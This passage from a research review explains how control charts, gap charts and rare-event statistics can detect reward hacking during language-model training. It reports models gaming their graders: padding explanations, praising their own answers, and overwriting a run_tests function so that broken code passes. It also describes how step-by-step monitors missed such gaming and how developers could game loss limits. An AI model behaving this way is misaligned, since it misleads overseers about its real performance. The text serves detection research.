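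METR's estimates of the multiple range from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). The later slope is also based on less than a year of models, and a line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one. Still, a change this large would very probably be a signal on a control chart with limits drawn around the earlier trend. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3.

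The break therefore establishes that OpenAI's recent models predict this particular code much better than the earlier trend implied. It leaves the cause open, and there are several candidates:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs after a long delay | The break shrinks when loss is plotted against computing power instead of time |
| More code of this kind in the training data | Loss on other kinds of text shows a smaller break |
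| A change in how the text is split into tokens | The break shrinks when loss is measured per character |
| Near-copies of the test code in the training data | The break disappears on code written after training |
| AI systems speeding up OpenAI's research | Methods that AI systems found explain much of the gain at equal computing power |

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, favours the delay, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Training data is another serious candidate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model recipes. They chose not to compare the models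 by their loss on one fixed dataset because the models had learned from different data. The same caution applies to OpenAI's series.

Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the figures may not be corrected for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer packs the same text into fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the uncorrected loss would understate the progress made before 2026. That would exaggerate the break but could not have caused the later fall. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, although the held-out dataset is small.

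Two earlier breaks show how easily people can settle on an explanation because of when a break occurred. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's rate of progress on a general capability index roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. People credited the first break to reinforcement learning on reasoning and the second to AI agents that help with research. But whatever sped up OpenAI's progress could also have sped up Anthropic's later. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, adds that several changes occurred within a few months of each other around the arrival of reasoning models, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer.

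The break also does not establish that the new models are correspondingly more capable. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, which the loss does not measure. Loss and capability can be only loosely connected, as shown by the Anthropic figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but capability scores of 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. For open-weight models, Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as the overall trend.

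The Anthropic figures come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to limit AI development, including that developers could easily game it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), explains the worry: a developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing. Gaming of that kind would raise the loss, so it can't explain the fall in 2026, and Kaplan is not accusing OpenAI of inflating its curve.

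*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to something that occurs in the test text. A milder version would be harder to spot. If a token makes up 1% of the text and the model gives it a probability of one in a billion, the loss rises by about $0.01 \times \ln(10^9)$, or 0.21, which is more than a year's improvement even at the 2026 rate. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice egregious cases if they could read the training data and algorithms. They are less sure about changes to the tokenizer or training for something other than predicting the next token, since either might have a legitimate purpose. Under a limit on loss, successful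 gaming could keep the reported loss level while the model became more capable, and a control chart of that loss would never signal.

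## Charting the gap between the trained score and an independent check

Jacob and Levitt caught cheating teachers because they looked at more than the scores. A developer can build a second measurement into the chart itself by plotting a quantity that gaming moves and real learning should leave alone. The simplest one is the difference between the proxy score $P_t$ and a reference score $R_t$:

$$g_t = P_t - R_t.$$

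If the model gets better at its task, both scores should rise together and the difference should hardly change. If it learns a trick that only the training judge rewards, the proxy rises alone and the gap widens. We can call a control chart of this difference, or of some other loss of agreement between the two scores, a gap chart. In this invented example, a training judge and an independent grader mark the same outputs at twelve checkpoints:

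| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score (%) | 50 | 53 | 54 | 57 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 66 | 69 | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| Reference score (%) | 40 | 42 | 45 | 47 | 49 | 52 | 54 | 57 | 58 | 59 | 59 | 58 |
| Gap (points) | 10 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |

With the first eight checkpoints as the baseline, the average gap is 10 points and the average moving range is 1.29, so the control limits are $10 \pm 3.4$, or 6.6 and 13.4. Eight checkpoints is a very short baseline. The gap crosses the upper limit at checkpoint 11, while the proxy score climbs at about the same pace throughout. The initial 10-point gap is harmless because it only reflects the training judge's more lenient grading. Using the same outputs for both scores removes much of the noise, as does using the same questions to compare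 two models.

Wang, Hao and colleagues, who built a test environment for this problem, describe a judge's score with a simple model in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the output, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as favoring long answers, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking raises the average of $B$ without raising real quality. If the reference grader has biases $B'$ and the noise averages out, the expected gap is $\operatorname{E}[B] - \operatorname{E}[B']$. Real quality cancels out, as the developer wants, but so does any bias that the two graders share.

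### Earlier curves of proxy and gold reward

Researchers have plotted pairs of curves like these for some years. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and optimised language models against smaller proxy models. They measured how far training had moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the same outputs. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

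$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy model. This curve rises, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls, while the proxy reward kept growing roughly in a straight line. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that such work often takes the proxy as given and does not ask how much optimisation its preference data can support.

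These curves were fitted to experiments and have no control limits, but their shape affects how to read a gap chart. A straight line and a curve that bends downwards start to separate well before the curve peaks. A gap chart can therefore signal while the model is still improving, so the developer also has to check the reference score before deciding whether to stop training.

### Planted biases in CHERRL

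In an ordinary run nobody knows when gaming began, so nobody can say whether an alarm came early or late. Wang, Hao and colleagues got around this by planting the flaw themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one language model marks each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge looks only for one planted feature and returns 1 if it finds it and 0 otherwise. The training reward is

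$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b_{\text{target}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main experiments, on a scale where the clean score runs from 0 to 1. The four planted features were particular words, a particular layout, a tone of blessing or reassurance, and praise by the model of its own answer. The researchers combined each with two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in all eight settings.

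The model exploited the planted bias in six of them. It never took up the reassuring tone on VerInstruct or the special layout on HealthBench, probably because those features are rare in such answers and the model seldom stumbled on them. In the other six, the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean reward levelled off or fell:

| Tasks | Planted bias | Onset (training step) | Range of onsets | Odds ratio |
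|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The onset is the first step at which two smoothed series have both reached their thresholds. One series is the average gap between the biased and clean rewards, and the other is the share of top-scoring answers that show the shortcut. Combining gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with share thresholds of 15, 20, 25 and 30% gives twelve estimates of the onset. The table gives the most frequent estimate and the range from earliest to latest.

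For the layout bias, the twelve estimates of when gaming began spread over 142 steps, so that run has no precise onset. The model learned the layout slowly. When Qwen3-4B was directly asked to produce each feature, it managed the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. Changing the size of the bonus had little effect on how fast the layout spread once it had appeared, but a larger bonus made it appear earlier.

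An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. Features associated with successful answers tended to take over sooner, presumably because training reinforced both together. Six runs are few, but if the pattern holds, reviewers will often find the earliest shortcuts unremarkable.

CHERRL's gap is less noisy than any a developer would have in practice. The clean score appears in both rewards, so its noise cancels exactly and the gap is 0.5 times the share of answers with the planted feature. A threshold of 0.08 therefore means the second judge found the feature in 16% of answers. Control limits could be much tighter than that. If 2% of answers contained a favoured phrase at the start of training, and each step had 256 independent answers, the gap would average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.0044. The upper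 limit would be 0.023, which corresponds to fewer than 5% of answers. Several attempts at the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so real limits would be somewhat wider.

### Finding the onset without the clean score

Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested whether a detector could find the onset from the training logs alone, without seeing the clean reward or knowing the planted bias. Their detector is an AI agent that compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at different steps and then narrows down when the transition happened. They compared it with general-purpose coding agents and with two simpler monitors. Each monitor judged 16 evenly spaced steps separately, using three examples from each. Both monitors were given the model's reasoning and answers, and one was also given the proxy score.

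| Detector | Total error in onset (steps) | Distance outside the reference ranges (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 of 6 |
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 of 6 |
| Four general coding agents | 198–420 | 80–329 | 0 of 6 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 217, on three runs | 172 | 3 of 6 |
| Step-by-step monitor with score | 300, on three runs | 255 | 3 of 6 |

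Both monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. A friendly closing line in a single medical answer looks innocent, and it becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer has one. Showing the monitor the proxy score did not help, which fits the argument that a high score looks the same whether it comes from real capability or gaming. The monitors lacked a comparison over time, which a control chart provides once someone has chosen the right quantity to plot.

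The comparison has no false-alarm rate, which is a serious weakness. The model had exploited the bias in all six test runs, so a detector that always reported gaming would have missed nothing. The agents also worked on finished logs, where a shortcut is easier to recognise because the last checkpoint is full of it.

### Large gaps that do no harm

Using a gap chart assumes that a growing gap means trouble. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) could check this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* because a program computed the true reward exactly. The model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that mattered. The policy has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the program could work out every minimal set of features that determines a decision. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against various faulty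 graders and recorded both the grader's reward and the true reward throughout.

One faulty grader rewarded explanations that cited enough features to guarantee the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad. In one late explanation it cited eight features where three were enough. On held-out policies, the proxy score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Other graders produced quite different combinations of gap and harm:

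| Grader used in training | Final gap in the training log | True score, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.000 | 0.731 → 0.838 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | +0.458 | 0.731 → 0.667 |
| Checks only the decision | +0.233 | 0.731 → 0.714 |
| Language model as judge | +0.036 | 0.731 → 0.865 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | −0.154 | 0.731 → 0.678 |
| Uses an outdated policy | −0.314 | 0.731 → 0.875 |

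The grader with the outdated policy had one of the largest gaps but did no harm. It marked nearly everything too low but still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and this kind of training depends mostly on the ranking. The grader that checked only the decision gave almost every attempt full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Its gap came from this useless reward rather than a learned exploit. An upward signal on the chart is therefore a reason to read the outputs, but the size of the gap does not measure the damage. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment with other models and settings, the grader overstated the truth by 0.14 to 0.31 every time, but the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original setup.

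A gap can also be large before any gaming starts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models from different companies. At each checkpoint they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge on medical questions, this share was 39% at the first checkpoint and rose to 65%. With the strong judge it stayed between 15 and 21%. A fixed alarm at 30% would have gone off at the first checkpoint of the weak-judge run. Control limits around an early baseline would not have flagged the initial 39% but could have caught the rise, provided the baseline came from before the exploitation grew.

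### The Evaluator Stress Test

The published method most similar to a gap chart with control limits is the Evaluator Stress Test, which Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) present in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. It tests individual answers and uses an alarm to monitor agreement between an AI judge and people.

To test an answer $y$, the method makes five versions with a different format and five with different wording. Changing the format might mean turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. Changing the content means paraphrasing the answer or extracting its main points while keeping the layout. The judge scores every version, and the method computes the average loss of score from each kind of change:

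$$\Delta_{\text{fmt}} = \operatorname{E}[J(y) - J(T_{\text{fmt}}(y))], \qquad \Delta_{\text{cnt}} = \operatorname{E}[J(y) - J(T_{\text{cnt}}(y))].$$

It then calculates

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and flags the answer if $G$ exceeds 0.6. In one of the paper's examples, a clear summary has $\Delta_{\text{fmt}} = 0.08$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}} = 0.15$, so $G$ is about 0.35. The judge gave it 8.1 out of 10 and people gave it 7.9.

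The other example is a repetitive summary full of bullet points, which the judge scored at 8.2 and people at 5.1. Its format effect is 0.31 and its content effect is −0.12, which gives a $G$ of 1.6. Akter and colleagues state that $G$ lies between 0 and 1, but that holds only when neither change raises the score. If the content effect were −0.40 instead, $G$ would be negative and the worse answer would not be flagged. $G$ can also wrongly flag a good answer. The altered versions have to keep the meaning of the original, so a sound judge's score may hardly change when a good answer is paraphrased. If $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ is only 0.02, a format effect of just 0.08 gives a $G$ of 0.8.

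The alarm on agreement works more like a control chart. It tracks the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's scores and human scores, and goes off when the loss of correlation exceeds its baseline mean by two standard deviations. When the researchers trained models to write summaries that GPT-4 would prefer, the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. The alarm went off at checkpoint 4, after a drop of 0.15. Across the experiments, alarms came a median of three checkpoints before the share of people's choices that favored the trained model's answers fell below 50%.

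That lead time is probably optimistic. The paper's protocol uses checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration, so an alarm at checkpoint 4 is based on a point that was also used to set the alarm limit. Limits estimated from five points are also imprecise. If the values were independent and normally distributed, a new value from an unchanged process would exceed a two-sigma limit estimated from five points about 7% of the time, or about once in 14 checkpoints.

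Correlation has another drawback as a plotted quantity, because real learning can move it. Suppose that human scores equal true quality, with standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and that the judge adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. Then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.84 means that $\sigma_q$ is 1.55 times $\sigma_e$. If training improves the weakest answers until the spread in quality is half as wide, the correlation falls to 0.61 without any gaming. In the experiments, human preference for the model's answers also declined, so a narrower spread can't be the whole explanation there, but a developer who saw only the correlation could not rule it out. The correlation can also fail to reveal a shortcut that the model uses in every answer. If every answer contains a phrase that the judge rewards, the bonus is the same for all of them, and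 the correlation recovers while the average gap is at its widest, so it makes sense to chart both the correlation and the average gap.

The two parts of the method complement each other. The format test caught 76.4% of format-based gaming but only 12 to 18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, because these remain when the layout changes. Tracking the correlation caught 67 to 71% of those, but it is more expensive because it needs human scores.

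### Precision when gaming is rare

With GPT-4 judging summaries, 74.2% of the answers the detector flagged were gamed (its precision), and it caught 78.6% of all gamed answers (its recall). In the paper's ablation study, the full detector had a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2% on all 1,200 human-annotated examples. Precision falls as gaming becomes rarer. Annotators classed 17.1% of those examples as gamed, but the share may be far lower in an ordinary run, especially early on, when an alarm would be most useful.

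If a fraction $\pi$ of outputs is gamed, the recall is $r$ and the detector wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of honest outputs, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Akter and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 6.2% at their usual settings. For 10,000 outputs, that gives:

| Outputs that are gamed | Gamed outputs flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
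| 17.1% | 1,344 | 514 | 72% |
| 5% | 393 | 589 | 40% |
| 1% | 79 | 614 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 619 | 1% |

When 1% of answers are gamed, about eight of every nine flags are false. Punishing every flagged answer would then mostly punish answers that weren't gamed. It would also make the detector part of the reward, as happened with the Qwen Team's monitor.

The overall share of flagged outputs can still be useful. Its expected value is $f + \pi(r-f)$, which rises from 6.9% to 9.8% if the gamed share grows from 1% to 5%. With 1,000 independent outputs at each checkpoint, a p-chart centred on 6.9% has an upper limit of 9.3%, so it would probably signal soon, even though most individual flags would still be wrong. This works only while the false-positive rate stays constant. If the model starts to use more headings for good reasons, the detector may flag more honest answers, which would make the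 chart signal even if gaming had not increased.

### Flaws that the proxy and the reference share

The main weakness of any gap chart is that the reference may share the proxy's flaws. In CHERRL, after training with the self-praise bias on VerInstruct, the model's score on IFBench, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5. The model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5 on Arena-Hard, so that benchmark would have ranked the gamed run above the honest one. Of the six models that exploited a bias, only two lost more than a point on Arena-Hard. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the evaluator favored some of the habits that the planted biases rewarded.

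Such shared preferences are common. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language-model evaluators on pairs of answers that differed in one stylistic feature. The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. When the answers differed in vagueness or jargon, the models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time.

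Two graders can also share a flaw because they work from the same instructions. In the strong-judge experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge and the panel agreed closely throughout, so a gap chart would not have revealed a problem. Three judge models with the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same three mostly preferred the untrained model's answers. Gupta and Joshi cite this result. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to faults it should avoid. The independent check in a gap chart therefore needs different criteria as well as a different model.

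An obvious remedy is to use several references, but they add less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine language models made errors on the same items. If the average correlation between the errors of $k$ judges is $\bar\phi$, their number of effectively independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Adding a different kind of grader, such as a program that checks facts or runs code,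 should help more than adding a tenth language model.

Human graders can also provide the check, and scoring a random sample of outputs can be enough. In CHERRL, the clean judge's scores differed from those of two of the researchers by 0.095 on average. If such differences are normally distributed around a stable mean near zero, their standard deviation is about 0.12. The average difference over 100 outputs then has a standard error of 0.012, so three-sigma limits lie 0.036 either side of the centre, tight enough to detect a gap of 0.08, the lowest threshold in CHERRL. But people too are drawn to confident, well-presented answers, so an expert should check some of the sampled outputs slowly against sources.

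Developers can also rotate graders, so that the model has no fixed set of preferences to learn. Akter and colleagues report that randomising the training judge raised the model's win rate with human raters from 52.1% to 58.7%. But Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found that models trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests adapted when the evaluator changed, exploiting whichever weakness still earned a reward. Rotation is safer for the reference, because the model is never trained on it. Developers may still keep choosing the checkpoints and training settings that the reference scores highly, and a grader they use only occasionally guards against this. Since a new grader needs a new baseline, developers should score a set of saved checkpoints with both the old and new graders before switching.

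## Charting how often known exploits appear

A gap chart can show that two graders have started to disagree, but not why. When developers know what a shortcut looks like, they can measure the share of outputs that use it. This exploit rate requires no reference score, and it should stay close to zero if the model isn't gaming the metric. A rise in the exploit rate is easier to interpret than a rise in the pass rate, because getting better at a task does not by itself make cheating more common.

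### A model that replaces its own tests

In *Steering RL Training* (2025), researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests` would evaluate the solution, but did not show its code. If the model wrote its own `run_tests`, that version replaced the real one. A useless program could then earn the full reward if it passed the model's own tests.

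Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this loophole in 0.09% of its outputs. It learned to exploit the loophole after about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. By the end, about 79% of its answers to held-out problems passed its own tests and failed the real ones. In another 14%, it replaced the tests but also solved the problem. The same model trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

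The final exploit rate is therefore 79% or 93%, depending on whether a correct answer with replaced tests counts as an exploit. The wider count suits a chart better because it depends less on how hard the problems are. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied the same loophole and wrote a definition that a program can apply. An output is a hack if its test function accepts a solution that fails the real tests. It is also a hack, even when the solution works, if the function accepts a placeholder that always returns 0, rejects the reference solution or checks strictly less than the real tests do.

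### How many hacks in a batch should raise an alarm?

Each training step in *Steering RL Training* produced 256 outputs, so at a hack rate of 0.09%, a batch contains 0.23 hacks on average. The researchers did not use control limits, but the usual p-chart formula would put the upper limit at 0.65%, or 1.67 hacks per batch. Two or more hacks in one batch would exceed that limit and count as a signal.

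That limit is too low. Three-sigma limits work best when the counts are roughly bell-shaped, whereas most of these batches contain no hacks at all. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives a better estimate of the false-alarm rate:

$$P(X \ge 2) = 1 - e^{-0.23}(1 + 0.23) \approx 0.023.$$

Two or more hacks in a batch would therefore turn up by chance about once in 44 steps, or four to five times in a 200-step run. Requiring at least three reduces false alarms to about once in 580 steps. No limit gives a rate in between, because the number of hacks in a batch is always a whole number.

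An alarm at three hacks is still fast when an exploit spreads quickly. If the odds of hacking double every three steps, the rate rises from 0.09% to half of all outputs in about 30 steps. The chart would typically signal around the ninth step, when the exploit rate is only 0.7%.

Growth that fast does occur. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with one billion parameters received a hidden reward for using the word "silver". Once the word caught on, the share of outputs containing it rose from near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps. A developer who checks for exploits only when saving a checkpoint, say every 50 steps, could miss the whole rise. Running the detector on the training outputs makes more sense, since the model produces them at every step anyway.

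The baseline needs far more data than one batch. *Steering RL Training* normally evaluated models with ten answers to each of 113 test problems. If the 0.09% rate came from such an evaluation, it was one hack in 1,130 outputs, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.002% to 0.5%. At 0.5%, a batch would contain three or more hacks about once in seven steps even if the model had not changed. Deng and colleagues sampled each of the 992 problems 1,024 times before training. That produced about a million outputs, enough to estimate a rate this low quite precisely.

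### Repeated attempts at one problem

The Poisson calculation also treats the outputs as independent, but the 256 outputs were 16 attempts at each of 16 problems, and a particular shortcut is more likely to appear on some problems than on others.

If the model hacks in 9% of its attempts at one problem in every hundred, and never on the rest, the average rate is still 0.09%. But the model attempts a vulnerable problem 16 times when it comes up, so several hacks may appear in the same batch. A batch would then contain three or more hacks about once in 34 steps, instead of once in 580.

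Developers can partly fix this by counting the problems on which the model hacked instead of the individual hacks. In the same example, a batch would contain hacks on two different problems only about once in 150 steps. If developers have measured the hacking rate on each problem, as Deng and colleagues did, they can also simulate thousands of ordinary batches and use the results to set the limit.

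SAS's *The RAREEVENTS Procedure*, a statistical software manual, warns against using rare-event charts on clusters such as cases of a contagious disease. Exploits in training can spread somewhat like this, since rewarding an exploit on one problem can make it more likely on others. The chart should detect this spread. Clustering within a problem, however, exists before anything has changed, so the baseline has to allow for it.

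### Charts for rare events

Hospitals have long had to monitor events that hardly ever happen. *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a textbook chapter, uses records of 2,193 births, in 16 of which the baby was short of oxygen. Most two-week periods had no cases, so a chart of the proportion is mostly a row of zeros. The chapter's alternatives are the T chart, which plots the time between cases, and the G chart, which plots the number of births between them. If $\bar{x}$ is the average number between cases, the G chart's control limits are

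$$\bar{x} \pm 3\sqrt{\bar{x}(\bar{x}+1)}.$$

The square root is always larger than $\bar{x}$, so the lower limit is always negative and the chart sets it to zero. A G chart can therefore signal that cases have become rarer (in this example, after 518 births without one) but never that they have become more common. That suits a hospital that wants to know whether a safety programme worked, but a developer looking for a spreading exploit needs to detect when cases become more common.

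SAS calculates the limits from the probabilities of different gaps, so the lower limit can be above zero. This helps little at a rate of 0.09%, where the average gap is about 1,100 outputs. With a false-alarm probability of 0.135% per gap, the usual figure for one side of a three-sigma chart, only two hacks in a row would count as a signal. The order of outputs within a batch also means little, because the model writes them all in parallel.

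A version of the CUSUM for yes-or-no data is more useful. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, define a running total $S_i = \max(0, S_{i-1} + w_i)$ with

$$w_i = \begin{cases} \ln OR - \ln(1 + p(OR-1)) & \text{if the event occurs,} \\ -\ln(1 + p(OR-1)) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the baseline rate and $OR$ is the smallest increase in the odds that the chart should detect. With $p = 0.0009$ and $OR = 2$, every hack adds 0.69 to the total and a batch without hacks subtracts 0.23. Reaching an alarm limit of 3.5 takes at least six hacks, fairly close together.

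Neuburger and colleagues compared four kinds of chart at the same false-alarm rate, and the CUSUM detected small increases fastest. Their lowest baseline was 1%. For rare events, the average waiting time is roughly inversely proportional to the baseline rate, so their figures can be converted to 0.09% and batches of 256:

| Exploit rate | Average steps to an alarm at three hacks in a batch | Average steps to a CUSUM alarm |
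|---|---|---|
| Unchanged at 0.09% | 580 | 625 |
| Doubles to 0.18% | 86 | 33 |
| Triples to 0.27% | 30 | 14 |

The CUSUM is clearly better when an exploit settles at a slightly higher rate or spreads slowly. When the odds double every three steps, the two methods signal at about the same time. The conversion assumes independent outputs, so hacks that cluster on a few problems would cause more false alarms than the table shows.

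### Predicting when hacking takes over

An exploit's starting rate seems to indicate how soon it will spread. Prime Intellect tested this by asking a model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarding one word at a time. "Forgotten", which appeared in 7.8% of stories at the start, reached half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight" began at 1.6% and took 18 steps, while "copper" began at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday" began at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that any exploit with a nonzero starting rate can spread, though a rare one takes longer. The lowest rates are consistent with counts of one, two and three stories in 640, so small differences between them mean little.

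Deng and colleagues found that a model's starting rate of hacking is not enough to predict when hacking will set in. They collected 325 training runs covering 33 recipes, meaning combinations of a starting model, an order of problems and training settings. Nearly all used the test-replacement loophole, and the rest let a model pass by memorising the examples in the prompt. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks. Some models with a higher starting rate reached onset later than models with a lower one. Allowing more attempts per problem or starting with the easiest problems could bring onset forward. Starting with the easiest problems perhaps had this effect because it left few correct answers to compete with the hacks late in training.

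Even runs of the same recipe varied widely. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five other runs of the same recipe, the prediction was off by 23.5% on average. One run is therefore a poor guide to how long the next will go before exploits appear.

Their simulator, SimHack, stores three probabilities for every training problem: that the model solves it, hacks it or does something else. At each simulated step it draws outputs from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for all problems according to which outputs earned a reward. The researchers estimate the size of these adjustments from a few real runs. After fitting SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The average error in the median onset was 11.3%, less than half that of the five real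 runs.

One of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero for both methods. Its runs probably never reached onset, and for such runs the researchers recorded the last training step instead. Leaving this recipe out raises the errors to 12.9% and 26.9%, and SimHack still has the lower error. The test was still favourable, because the simulator had learned from runs with the same problems and loophole. The simulator can't predict the spread of an exploit that is absent from its reference runs.

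SimHack is more useful for planning than for raising alarms. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four problem orders, which delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders. A developer could also use its predictions to decide when to inspect outputs most often. But a 50% hacking rate, which marks onset, is far too late for an alarm. A chart that signals at three hacks in a batch would usually signal when the rate is around 1% or lower.

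### Estimating rates too small to count

If a model uses an exploit once in a million outputs, counting it directly would take millions of samples. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling, a technique that makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The researchers gave the model the opening words of a line of reasoning that might lead to an exploit, and let it finish. They then weighted each exploit by how likely the model would have been to write that opening itself:

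$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

Here $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model under study would write opening $y_i$, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the model that supplied the opening would write it. If the supplier is a thousand times as likely as the model under study to write an opening, an exploit that follows it counts as a thousandth of an exploit.

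The openings have to sound natural to the model, or their weights become tiny. EleutherAI therefore made a copy of the model and trained it on exploitative programs without any reasoning. When the copy then reasoned before answering, its reasoning often led to exploits but still resembled the original model's. The group compared the resulting estimates with direct counts at several points in training:

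| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Counted exploit rate |
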